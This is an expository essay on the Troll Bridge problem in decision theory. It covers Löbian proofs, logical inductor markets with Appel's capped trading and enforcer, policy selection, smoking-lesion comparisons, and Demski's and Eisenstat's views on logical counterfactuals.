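The algorithm works in stages called days. Each day, a theorem prover may add to a list of proved statements, and the traders buy and sell shares. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents amounts to a probability of 0.8. The algorithm searches for prices at which purchases and sales roughly cancel out. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit such a market, which roughly means making unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If proved statements went on selling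 for 90 cents, a simple trader could keep buying them at a sure profit. Prices must therefore follow the proofs in the long run, but this requirement does not determine how closely they must do so on a particular day.

An agent can use these prices to make decisions. On round n, it uses the prices from day n to compute the conditional expectation of each action, then picks the action with the higher expectation. The traders influence these expectations through conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if the agent does not take the specified action.

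*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how a rich trader could exploit this. In the five-and-ten problem, one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $5 bill pays 5 and that the $10 bill pays less. The agent therefore takes the $5, which makes the first bet correct and voids the second, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same on the next round. If the agent explored, it would sometimes take the $10, and the trader would lose its money on the second bet. In Troll Bridge, however, the troll punishes exploration.

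### The proof for a logical inductor

*Troll Bridge* omits the derivation for logical inductors, but Demski had sketched one in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. Let X(n) be "if the agent crosses on round n, the bridge blows up". For an agent that uses day n's prices on round n, the argument is:

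1. Suppose that the theorem prover has found a proof of X(n) by day n, and that the agent crosses on round n.
2. Either the agent was exploring or it judged crossing to be the better action.
3. If n is large enough, day n's prices reflect the proof, and the agent judged crossing to be worse. So it was exploring.
4. The bridge therefore blows up. This shows that, for large enough n, X(n) is true if the prover finds a proof of it by day n.
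5. By Löb's theorem, X(n) is provable for large enough n. The agent then crosses only when it explores.

Demski adds that the inductor can tell whether n is large enough by checking how close to consistent its beliefs about such matters are. He had not checked the sketch in detail. Because the sketch concerns proofs found by a certain day, step 5 needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem, such as Critch's, and the extra conditions that form requires.

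Paul Christiano wrote in the comments that he did not believe the argument. He warned that both Löb's theorem and the words "sufficiently large" needed great care, and he suggested a test case in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wants the agent to cross. Step 3 might fail in this case, because the trader's money could keep the price of crossing high after the proof appears.

Demski replied that the answer depends on the kind of inductor. In some versions, a statement's probability jumps to 100% as soon as the prover proves it. A proof that crossing is bad would then eliminate the rich trader immediately, and step 3 would hold. In other versions, the probability of a proved statement rises quickly but not immediately. Demski expected much the same result for these, but acknowledged that the delay might block the proof.

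### Letting the market doubt a proof

Appel worked through Christiano's case in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) and concluded that an inductor whose probabilities jump to 100% probably ends up refusing to cross. Appel also found a loophole that seems to lead to the same failure in the original algorithm, which had looked more promising because its probabilities need not jump.

The loophole comes from the rule that keeps traders within their budgets. The algorithm scales down a trader's purchase only if the purchase could take the trader over its budget in some outcome consistent with the proofs found so far. Shares in a proved statement cannot lose money in any such outcome, so the rule does not limit them. A trader with little money can wait for the proof and then order the largest number of shares it can name, which outweighs any richer trader on the other side. A proof that crossing is fatal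 would therefore convince the agent however the money was first divided among the traders, as step 3 requires.

The loophole also undermines the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem. Once the prover shows that taking the $10 bill pays 10, a small trader can buy enough shares to make the agent take it. Appel strongly suspects that a suitable order of proofs could make any given inductor settle on either bill, much as the search order determined the outcome for Benson-Tilsen's agents.

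To close the loophole, Appel limits how many shares a trader can move in a day. The trader can move one share for each dollar it would have left if all its open bets turned out as badly as possible. A trader with a budget of $10 that could lose $4 on its open bets can move 6 shares, and if it orders 60, the market scales the order down to 6. The limit also applies to proved statements, so a rich enough trader can keep the price of a proved statement well below a dollar.

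In reply to a reader, Appel explained that the Löbian argument needs the agent to believe X if a proof of X appears. The cap can prevent the agent from believing X. If the agent found a proof that crossing is fatal, it would doubt the proof, cross anyway and be safe. The implication that Löb's theorem needs is then missing, so the proof never appears.

### The enforcer

Appel must still show that some capped market gets the agent across. He rescales the usual problem so that a safe crossing is worth $1, staying is worth 50 cents and an explosion is worth nothing. He then adds a trader called the enforcer, which waits until the market's value for staying has settled to within half a cent of 50 cents.

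From then on, the enforcer bets on safe crossings whenever their price falls below 51 cents, using contracts that are void if the agent stays. It buys more as the price falls, and at 50.5 cents it would spend everything it has. Unless the other traders can sell more than the enforcer can buy, crossing is worth more than 50.5 cents and staying is worth less. The agent then crosses on every round except those where it stays in order to explore.

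Appel proves that all the other traders together can initially move at most 7 shares a day, and that this limit falls as the enforcer's winnings grow. Their bets are also bad, because they receive at most 51 cents for a share that will almost always cost them a dollar. If the agent explores on 2% of rounds and crosses on half of those, the enforcer makes an average of about 47.5 cents per round on a share it buys for 51 cents.

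The others could still win money from the enforcer through a long, lucky run of exploratory crossings, and they might then be able to push the price down. Appel was extremely confident that this is very unlikely if the enforcer starts with enough money. Appel cited gambler's ruin results but did not know the exact theorem to use.

A simplified version of the game, in which every bet settles immediately and exploration is truly random, supports this confidence. Each dollar the others gain is a dollar the enforcer loses, so the others catch up only when they hold half the total. If the odds are never better than fair, a player who cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-k chance of ever multiplying their money by k. If the enforcer starts with $1,393 and the others with $7, the others have to turn $7 into $700, so their chance of catching up is at most 1%. The real market is harder to analyse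 because bets can stay open for a long time and the exploration is only pseudorandom.

The order in which the prover reports outcomes also matters. If it reported explosions promptly but confirmed safe crossings slowly, the enforcer would take its losses long before it collected its winnings. Appel therefore assumes that the prover isn't biased towards reporting explosions first. This holds if the agent observes its payoff right after each round.

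The capped market is not strictly a logical inductor. A trader that increases its bets fast enough can exploit it, because the prices of proved statements rise towards a dollar too slowly. Appel says that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds, because the proofs can use traders that stay within the cap. Appel still called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution not to use exploration steps.

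The construction also depends on a designer who already knows that crossing is good and gives the enforcer its money. An equally rich trader that bet against crossing could keep the agent off the bridge. The agent would then cross only to explore, the troll would blow up the bridge each time, and the trader would win its bets. So the starting distribution of wealth decides the outcome, as the initial guess did for the reinforcement learner. This agent is still an improvement on one that refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs are.

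### Why 95% certainty is not enough for Löb's theorem

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's related observation that Löb's theorem fails if □X means "X has probability at least 0.95" instead of "X is provable".

The problem is fact (b), which says that □(X → Y) and □X together give □Y. Proofs can be combined without losing certainty, but probable beliefs can't. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.95 to X and 0.95 to "if X, then Y". X and the conditional each have a 5% chance of being false, but they can't both be false, because the conditional is true whenever X is false. Y could be false in either case, so its probability may be as low as 0.90. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski derives the general result that two beliefs with probabilities above c guarantee only that their joint consequence has a probability above 2c − 1.

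The proof of Löb's theorem uses fact (b) to get from □S to □X, where S is the proof's self-referential sentence. With the new meaning of □, this step guarantees only that X has a probability of at least 0.90, even if the agent is sure enough about its own beliefs to supply the other premise, □□S. The assumption □X → X applies only when X has a probability of at least 0.95, so the proof stops there. Raising the threshold to 0.99 raises the guarantee to 0.98, which is closer to the threshold but still below it.

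Demski gives a more intuitive explanation in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). He reads Löb's theorem as the claim that an agent trusts its belief in a statement only if it already believes the statement. This is clearly wrong for uncertain beliefs, because a person can think their opinion about X is very probably accurate while considering X unlikely.

Eisenstat's observation doesn't help the agents in the earlier proofs, because they assign probability one to whatever they prove. In those proofs □ still means provability, so Löb's theorem applies. The observation matters for agents that act on their degrees of belief and whose beliefs can lag behind their proofs, as in Appel's capped market.

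Other self-referential arguments may survive the change. Payor's lemma states that if □(□X → X) → X is provable, then X is provable. Demski showed that a probabilistic version holds under fairly modest assumptions, though he had not confirmed that they were reasonable. The lemma would be difficult to use at the bridge, because crossing would have to be fatal whenever the agent is confident that believing X would make X true. An agent could have that confidence without believing X, and then cross safely on purpose.

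### Choosing a policy early

An agent could also try to make its decision before it finds the proof. The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* does this in two stages. It runs its inductor to an early day, f(n), which might be log n, and uses the prices from that day to choose a policy. The policy is a program that turns the more informed prices from day n into an action.

This helps in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. By day n, the agent has worked out whether the predictor left one of the boxes empty, and either way it sees no reason not to take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves that box empty. But if the agent chooses its policy before it knows what the predictor will do, it can commit to taking only that box. The predictor can work out this policy, so it fills the box.

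Demski is fairly sure that the method only delays failure at the bridge. In the box problem, the harmful information takes longer to compute as n increases, so if f grows slowly enough, the prices on day f(n) never reflect it. But at the bridge, one Löbian proof covers every sufficiently large round. Suppose the proof first affects prices on day 20. An agent that decides with day n's prices stops crossing on round 20. An agent that decides with day f(n)'s prices, where f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, stops crossing at about round one million.

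If f stopped growing, it would keep the proof out, but the agent would always have to choose its policies using crude beliefs. When Stuart Armstrong suggested checking for certain problems at the very start, Demski similarly answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise these problems or decide what to do about them.

Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which an even earlier market decides how to use the early market. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from more kinds of harmful information but also lead the earliest stage to make more silly decisions. He thinks no general method can remove this trade-off, because a market that is too early is one that has taken in too little information.

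### Stopping and rolling back

In *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*, the forum user Chantiel thought that an EDT agent could cross the bridge if it controlled what it thought about. Chantiel would reason, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross", and then stop thinking about it. To give an agent this ability, Chantiel proposed an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which the agent would regularly consider taking.

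This could block the derivation, because an agent that avoids certain lines of thought may never find a proof that crossing is fatal, even if one exists. The agent could then cross for an ordinary reason, and the troll would not blow up the bridge. Chantiel was unsure whether a more complicated proof would still apply to such an agent.

Demski first replied that ordinary EDT has no such action, because it computes all its expectations before it chooses. Chantiel would therefore have to start with an agent that can vary how long it thinks, such as one built on a logical inductor. Demski also asked what would make the agent stop, since if its reason is the Troll Bridge proof, it has already seen the proof.

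Demski also pointed out that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking very early to avoid it. But an inductor's early beliefs are unreliable, so an agent that stops this early can't reliably judge which thoughts are harmful. If it wrongly decides that a useful line of thought is dangerous, it has no way to discover the mistake.

In Chantiel's other proposal, an agent that finds the proof restores the beliefs it held before, marks that line of reasoning as forbidden and searches elsewhere. Doing this for every piece of bad news would make the agent far too confident, so Chantiel suggested letting it choose its own rule for rolling back. The agent would reject a rule that erased all bad news, because that would lead to poor decisions, but it might accept one that erased only Troll Bridge proofs.

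An agent that restored its old beliefs exactly would follow the same reasoning again and find the same proof. It therefore has to keep some record, such as the list of forbidden lines of thought, and Demski argues that it could use this record to work out what it had erased. To avoid this, the agent would have to decide whether to roll back using only information it had before it found the proof, which is the same as deciding when to stop thinking.

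Complete forgetting can also cause trouble. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that the being is doing this. An agent that realises this and then forgets it will carry on as usual and be punished, without knowing how to get the reward. The example shows that an agent cannot safely treat a forgotten thought as one it never had. It does not show that rolling back would fail at the bridge, because the troll punishes only the reason for crossing.

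### The price of loose logic

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects to getting agents to cross by having them reason loosely, because improving such an agent's beliefs can make its decisions much worse. If a proved statement sells for 90 cents, a buyer is sure to make 10 cents, and by ordinary standards the market should correct the price. But if Appel's market removed its cap so that traders could correct the price at once, the Löbian argument would apply again and the agent would stop crossing.

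The same is true of the other proposals. If the policy-selecting agent uses a later, better-informed market to choose its policy, it finds the proof sooner. An agent that stops thinking or rolls back its beliefs loses its protection if it follows every argument to the end. Demski knows of good reasons for beliefs to follow logic more closely, but none for making an exception at the bridge.

The exception arguably does no harm in the Troll Bridge problem. In Appel's market, the agent crosses because it would doubt a proof of disaster, but no such proof exists, so it never has to doubt a real one. However, the cap applies to every statement, so the market will also underprice many theorems that have nothing to do with trolls. To limit the exception to the bridge, a designer would need to know in advance which proofs the agent should be able to doubt.

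Demski still finds loose reasoning interesting, especially if someone can give a principled reason for it. He concedes to Chantiel that every solution must give up something similar, since an agent whose expectations follow its proofs completely will refuse to cross. His own proposal makes the agent's probabilities follow its proofs strictly and loosens only its counterfactual expectations.

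## What crossing would tell the agent about itself

An agent needs protection from the Löbian proof only if the proof misleads it. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English: only an inconsistent logic would let me prove that crossing is a good idea, so I had better not cross. Demski accepted this summary and agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he didn't find it obviously sane either.

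### Does the argument start from a contradiction?

Another commenter suspected that the problem was ill-posed, like Russell's paradox. The commenter argued that if PA is inconsistent, mathematics is unreliable and the agent should stay. If PA is consistent, an agent that crosses can't have proved that crossing gives −10, so we can't assume both the crossing and the proof. On this view, a proof is worthless once it reaches the line "PA is inconsistent".

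Demski answered that logic allows any supposition. The usual proof that A implies ¬¬A supposes A and then supposes ¬A. These conflict, so if A is true, ¬A is false, which proves the implication. A logic that banned conflicting suppositions would lose this proof and much ordinary reasoning. Demski thought the commenter might want something like relevance logic, a nonstandard system in which a proof must use its assumptions. But as far as he knew, even relevance logic allows an assumption that conflicts with an earlier one.

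"PA is inconsistent" is the arithmetical sentence □⊥. A consistent PA cannot refute □⊥, so adding it to PA produces a system that is still consistent, though probably wrong about its own proofs. An agent that supposes it crosses is reasoning inside such a system.

The commenter then parodied the argument by replacing "U = −10" with "1 = 2". Suppose the agent crosses and PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2. Then PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2 is "true" within PA, and by Löb's theorem crossing implies 1 = 2. If this worked, PA would prove that the agent stays, and thereby prove its own consistency.

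Demski found an extra □ in the parody. The suppositions show that PA *proves* 1 = 2, but Löb's theorem requires 1 = 2 itself, which the argument never derives. The real derivation avoids this problem because the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Given that the agent crosses, □⊥ therefore implies U = −10, with no □ in front of it. Demski told the commenter that the real difficulty was Löb's theorem, which is strange enough by itself. The commenter said the proof still felt wrong.

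### From the action back to its cause

Eisenstat thinks this argument is valid but answers the wrong question. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, he singles out the step from "the agent takes the risky action" to "the agent's search for a proof succeeded". The step is valid because the code gives the agent no other way to take that action. But the search causes the action, so the step goes from an effect back to its cause. He argues that people don't reason this way when they ask what *would* happen if the agent took the action.

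He compares the correct procedure to cutting the incoming arrows in a causal graph. For example, someone who hears a fire alarm should suspect smoke, because smoke usually sets it off. But someone deciding whether to press the alarm's test button should cut the arrow from smoke to alarm, and so expect noise and annoyed colleagues but no smoke.

In a causal graph of Troll Bridge, one path would run from the consistency of PA through the result of the agent's search to its action, and another would run from the consistency of PA to the troll. If we cut the arrow into the action and make the agent cross, this doesn't change whether PA is consistent, and the agent gets +10.

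However, nobody knows how to draw such a graph for mathematical facts. Unlike an alarm, which can sound without smoke, an agent with this code can't cross without a successful search. Eisenstat concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of cutting the arrows. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested adding a causal ordering to logic, in which every cause implies its effect but an implication need not be causal. The agent would then accept a proof about utility only if no step went causally backwards. This was only a sketch, and it would have to address a problem that came up earlier with proof lengths: predicting a different program that depends on the same mathematical facts seems to require some backward reasoning.

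### The case for the agent

Demski objects that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. A commenter asked whether this was fair, giving the example of a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise. The man doesn't choose whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski replied that he was describing how the agent decides, regardless of what it believes about causes. The agent works out what each action implies and chooses on that basis, as one would with something under one's control. Proponents of CDT similarly accuse followers of EDT, who wouldn't accept the description either, of acting as if correlation were causation.

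A different commenter imagined the agent admitting that it can control the consistency of PA, and adding that a rolling ball can too. If the ball stopped and also kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent. People call this impossible only because it would be inconsistent, and an agent that relies on PA has no proof that inconsistency is impossible. Likewise, if the agent's code implies that it won't do something and it does it anyway, it makes PA inconsistent. The imagined agent concludes that anyone who wants it to decide differently should change the logic it uses.

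Demski did not accept the example of the ball. PA proves ¬(A ∧ ¬A) for any statement A, where ∧ means "and", so the agent can rule out a ball that both stops and rolls without knowing whether PA is consistent. As another comment put it, consistency can be expressed in two ways. The agent believes that no statement is true together with its negation, but the troll's test depends on ¬□⊥, which is about coded proofs and which PA does not prove.

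But the defence doesn't depend on the ball. An agent that reasons in PA can't rule out □⊥, and its code ensures that it crosses only if □⊥ is true. Anyone who knew the code and saw the agent cross should therefore expect an explosion, so the agent seems to be right about what kind of agent it is. The commenter who had spoken for the agent added that a poor result does not prove a mistake. An agent designed to act only when certain of its own consistency would never do anything, but it wouldn't be reasoning badly, because that certainty does not exist.

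Demski said he had no direct objection to the idea that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing something PA proves it will not do, but he had two indirect ones. It seems absurd for the agent to be certain that the bridge will collapse if it crosses when, in a sense, it thinks so only because it thinks so. Agents that reason this way also get poor results.

One commenter went further and argued that the agent's counterfactual is correct. If a theory neither proves nor refutes a statement, then imagining the statement true should give the same result as adding it as an axiom. For example, imagining the axiom of choice true in the set theory ZF should give ZFC. PA plus "the agent crosses" proves that PA is inconsistent, so the agent should expect an explosion. This makes counterfactuals easy to define, but it assumes that they are only logical consequences, which Eisenstat denies.

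Eisenstat noted that PA's inability to prove its own consistency, considered as a defence of the proof-length conjecture, does not explain why PA gives a definite answer about the risky action. To him, it was as if PA had invented a causal mechanism by which the agent controls PA's consistency, and he had not expected to find one. He allowed that a better understanding of the proof might make sense of it. One reader suggested that the agent's free choice literally *causes* PA to be inconsistent, but mostly did not believe this.

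The certainty is less mysterious than Eisenstat's description suggests. PA does not decide whether it is consistent or whether the agent crosses. It proves only that the two are linked, and the agent's code explains the link. His worry therefore matters most for an agent that uses the link to decide what to do, and little for someone who uses it to predict the agent.

### Observers and choosers

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent's counterfactuals are right for someone watching it from outside but wrong for the agent while it decides. On this view, an observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent. The agent itself should consider only what crossing would cause, because its logic controls its behaviour and not the other way round. Demski agreed with all of this and said it was the problem he had been pointing out.

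*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* illustrates a similar difference with a well-known pair of English sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if a second assassin was ready to act. Conditioning on an action gives a statement of the first kind. An observer can soundly infer "If the agent crossed, PA is inconsistent", but the agent needs to know whether PA *would be* inconsistent if it crossed.

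The distinction might seem to rule out too much in an example from one commenter, where a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. By Löb's theorem, an agent can prove directly that this bridge is safe. It therefore doesn't need to reason from its own action, though it seems sensible to argue that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross.

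The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross. Someone replied that, besides knowing this equivalence, the agent has to know whether the bridge's safety really depends on the decision. Suppose I know that an ordinary bridge is unsafe and that I won't cross it. "The bridge is safe" and "I cross" are then both false, so each is true if and only if the other is, but I should still stay off. An observer, who isn't making the choice, can use the equivalence without knowing why it holds.

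### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists had argued about inferences like this long before Troll Bridge, often using a story called the smoking lesion. In the story, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. An agent would enjoy smoking but knows that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. On the usual account, an agent that follows EDT would not smoke, even though abstaining would not remove the lesion.

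Demski lines up the two problems like this:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden condition | The lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| Action it leads to | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it causes | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent refuses | Smoking is correlated with cancer | Crossing provably leads to an explosion |

In both Troll Bridge and the smoking lesion problem, the conclusion seems wrong to most people. Demski thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original is set up. He also uses the comparison to explain why the proof-based agent behaves like an EDT agent. Both agents add an action to what they know and see what follows, as they would with an observation. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he calls this the inferential theory of counterfactuals.

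The two problems differ in how strong the evidence is. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 90% of them smoke, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then about 43% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 3% of non-smokers. A follower of EDT who loved smoking and did not much mind the illness could still decide to smoke. At the bridge, crossing makes an explosion certain, so no payoffs can make the risk worthwhile.

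The evidence also has a different origin. The lesion's link with smoking is a medical fact that holds before the agent starts to deliberate, whereas the link between crossing and inconsistency exists because the agent acts on its proofs. If the agent's conditional expectations did not have to follow its proofs, it might cross with a consistent logic, and the link would disappear.

The lesion causes cancer whether or not people smoke, but an inconsistent logic does harm only if the agent crosses, so staying off the bridge is a real precaution. A CDT agent would smoke however likely it was to have the lesion, but it would refuse to cross if it thought PA was probably inconsistent. At the bridge, CDT and EDT disagree only about how likely inconsistency is *if the agent crosses*.

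A common defence of EDT in the smoking case is the tickle defence. The lesion presumably works by giving people an urge to smoke, and an agent can notice its own urges. Once it knows how strong its urge is, deciding to smoke gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke.

This defence does not help the probabilistic agent at the bridge. The agent would have to know that its probability of crossing is above zero, since the troll punishes only crossings caused by the chicken rule. It can't prove this, because if PA were inconsistent, it would refute crossing and the probability would be zero. A proof that the probability is above zero would therefore also prove that PA is consistent. If the agent could instead *observe* that the chicken rule had not made it cross, it would face another problem. PA proves that the agent crosses only because of that rule, so after this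 observation crossing would have probability zero, and the expectation conditional on crossing would be 0/0.

### The queen sacrifice

Demski's other comparison is to a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves. She concludes that she should expect to miss the checkmate if she endangers her queen, so she plays something else.

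Demski thinks she has the order wrong and should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish. If she assumes from the start that making the move would show her to be a fool, she may avoid a good move just because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because she avoids it.

This circle can sustain itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the player is off form one day in ten. On those days she plays the sacrifice half the time, and when she does, she finds the checkmate 20% of the time. On good days she would find it 95% of the time if she played the sacrifice. Another move would win 60% of the time. If she always plays the sacrifice on good days, her sacrifices win about 91% of the time, so her record supports playing it. If she never plays it on good days, her record contains only the sacrifices from her bad days, which win 20% of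 the time, so it supports avoiding the sacrifice.

The chess player could have either habit, but an agent that respects proofs cannot have the good one at the bridge, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that crossing is fatal, whatever the agent believed at the start. Demski says that the defences of EDT he has given elsewhere work for examples like the chess one but fail at the bridge.

A commenter doubted that the chess player was making a mistake. If she has only some evidence that the sacrifice works, she can sensibly apply the rule that queen sacrifices usually fail. Demski agreed, but objected to counting the imagined move as extra evidence that she is a bad player and then using that evidence to reject the move.

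The commenter answered with the example of a chess player whose three subroutines vote on each move. Timmy likes moving big pieces, Johnny likes good chess, and Spike tries to win given what the other two are like. Nobody knows how much weight each vote carries. Moves A and B both begin a plan that would win 80% of the time if Johnny played alone, but Timmy would ruin it. Move C would win 75% of the time. Timmy gives no support to A, a little to B and full support to C. Spike wants to start the plan only if he and Johnny can outvote Timmy, so he votes for A and against B. If B wins anyway, Timmy probably has a lot of influence, and the plan will probably fail. Spike is right to infer from a move how well the player will play later.

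Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to expect more foolish moves after a foolish-looking one, and that if the agent at the bridge is doing the same thing, its reasoning is reasonable too. But he still thought the reasoning made no sense if the move looked foolish only because of the foolish moves expected to follow it. Spike avoids this circularity because he knows about Timmy's tastes before he considers any particular move.

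The proof-based agent arguably has an independent reason to treat crossing as a sign that something has gone wrong with it, since it never takes risks. The probabilistic agent lacks this reason, because crossing becomes such a sign only once it has concluded that crossing is bad. Demski therefore finds the probabilistic agent's reasoning circular, and he wanted the discussion to focus on this agent.

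### What counts as a bad reason

All of this assumes that the troll punishes reasons that are actually bad. Chantiel, who suggested that an agent could stop thinking before it found the proof, couldn't find a definition of a bad reason that would make every EDT agent fail and let other agents succeed.

One definition Chantiel considered was that an agent crosses for a bad reason if it follows the chicken rule, or if it expects a good result when crossing provably leads to a bad one. The Löbian argument then seems to apply to any agent that compares counterfactual expectations, however it calculates them, as long as it expects more than −10 from staying:

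1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crossed either because of the chicken rule or because it expected more than −10 from crossing.
3. The chicken rule is a bad reason by definition. Expecting more than −10 is also a bad reason, because PA proves that crossing gives −10.
4. Either way the bridge blows up, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing gives −10.

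Demski replied that this definition begs the question because it assumes that agents ought to evaluate actions by what they can prove. The troll naturally punishes agents that don't, and the only surprise is that it also stops agents that do. The trouble is clearer with a simpler troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses and PA proves that crossing gives −10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so even a program that crosses without thinking gets blown up. No agent can cross safely, so the problem fails Demski's test, which requires that the agent could simply have crossed.

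Demski picks a troll to suit the decision theory he is criticising, rather than applying one definition of a bad reason to every agent. His standard is that the theory's own supporters should agree that the reason looks bad. Someone who thinks agents should evaluate actions by proof, for example, will probably agree that an inconsistent logic is a bad basis for crossing, so the troll tests for inconsistency. Demski considered a more direct definition, that a reason is bad if the action is bad by the agent's own way of judging consequences, but found it too vague in cases like the chicken rule.

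Even his own examples may not meet this standard. Some defenders of proof-based agents have told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls PA's consistency, so its reasoning is not bad and the problem is unfair. Demski agrees that his case against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on this point. The standard therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the agent's reasoning is bad.

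Chantiel then applied the standard to Demski's theory, which requires an agent's counterfactual expectations to match what happens when it takes the action. Under that theory, an expectation that does not match reality should be a bad reason for crossing. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses because it expects more. Chantiel argued that the agent's expectation doesn't match reality, so the bridge blows up and Löb's theorem applies again.

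The mistake is in the words "doesn't match reality". The argument supposes only that PA proves crossing gives −10. To show that the agent's expectation is wrong, Chantiel had to assume that crossing actually gives −10, which the argument was supposed to establish. Demski pointed out that Chantiel had dropped the □ without justification, and Chantiel agreed.

Chantiel still thought that an agent ignoring a proof of disaster would be crossing for a bad reason. But a troll that punished this would punish everyone whose expectations differ from what they can prove. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a similar troll, which blows up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual expectation differs from its conditional expectation. That troll punishes any way of deciding that differs from EDT, and EDT agents don't cross, so obviously nobody should.

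## Counterfactuals that need not follow what is proved

In *Troll Bridge*, the agent does not cross because a proof that crossing gives −10 determines what it expects from crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes an agent that fully respects logic and still crosses. This agent chooses using a separate counterfactual expectation, which need not follow such a proof.

### The step that fails

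Suppose the earlier agent that weighs probabilities is changed only in the last line of its code, so that it picks the action with the higher counterfactual expectation. X is again the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". If PA proves X, the conditional expectation of crossing is still −10, but the last line now ignores it. The step in the Löbian proof from "the agent crosses" to "the chicken rule made it cross" therefore no longer follows. The agent may have crossed because its counterfactual expectation for crossing was higher, which the troll does not punish.

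The argument about the proof-based agent fails at the corresponding step. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski infers from the agent's source code that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing gives +10 or 0. If the code instead compares counterfactual expectations, crossing shows only that the agent's expectation for crossing was higher than its expectation for not crossing.

In Demski's example, an agent's counterfactual expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Calculating them doesn't require dividing by the probability of crossing, so the agent doesn't need a chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

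1. Suppose PA proves X. The conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10.
2. The counterfactual expectations are still +10 and 0, so the agent crosses.
3. It would have crossed whatever PA proved, so its crossing is no sign that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the bridge holds and U = +10.
4. PA therefore cannot get from □X to X, and Löb's theorem does not supply a proof of X.

Without that proof, the conditional expectation does not fall either. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to PA being inconsistent, its conditional expectation for crossing is 9.99998, and its counterfactual expectation can be the same. The two expectations differ only under the supposition in step 1.

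In this example, someone has written the right numbers into the agent. A commenter objected that an unshakeable belief in a payoff of +10 is not a reasonable answer, even if it is harmless here. The commenter wanted a method that makes the decision to cross depend only on what the agent otherwise thinks about PA's consistency.

### Eisenstat's permissive theory

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in the broad sense. Demski resisted it for a long time because he did not believe anyone could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were. He gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think anyone needed to. Eisenstat treated counterfactuals as opinions that have to meet a few conditions, like beliefs in probability theory. The inventors of probability theory would have gone astray if they had first tried to settle the correct beliefs for every situation. They instead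 left beliefs open and looked for rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of A and ¬A add up to 1.

Demski calls the most liberal version permissive CDT. It adds statements of the form C(A|B), meaning "if B were true, A would be true", and its main axiom is:

*C(A|B) and B together imply A.*

Suppose an agent believes that if it crossed, the bridge would hold. If it crosses and the bridge explodes, the belief is false by the axiom. The agent can therefore test any counterfactual about one of its actions by taking that action. The axiom doesn't restrict what the agent believes about actions it doesn't take. Other axioms are allowed if they are weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the action that looks best counterfactually, and it experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up.

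One reader asked whether a counterfactual should be a statement, rather than a probability that A would be true if B were. Demski had been leaning towards treating it as a probability. He thought the only important difference was that a statement can form part of a longer statement, and he hoped the probability of the statement C(A|B) would equal the counterfactual probability.

Stalnaker's thesis, a similar idea about ordinary conditionals, fails badly. It holds that the probability of "if A, then B" is P(B|A). If this remains true whatever the agent learns, the conditional has probability 1 after the agent learns B and 0 after it learns ¬B. Weighting each by its chance gives 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(¬B), so P(B|A) would always equal P(B). But a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six, and a 1/3 chance given that it lands on an even number. Demski admitted that his counterfactual version might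 be just as hopeless.

### A bet that always loses

Demski rejects the permissive theory because of a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. He concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones.

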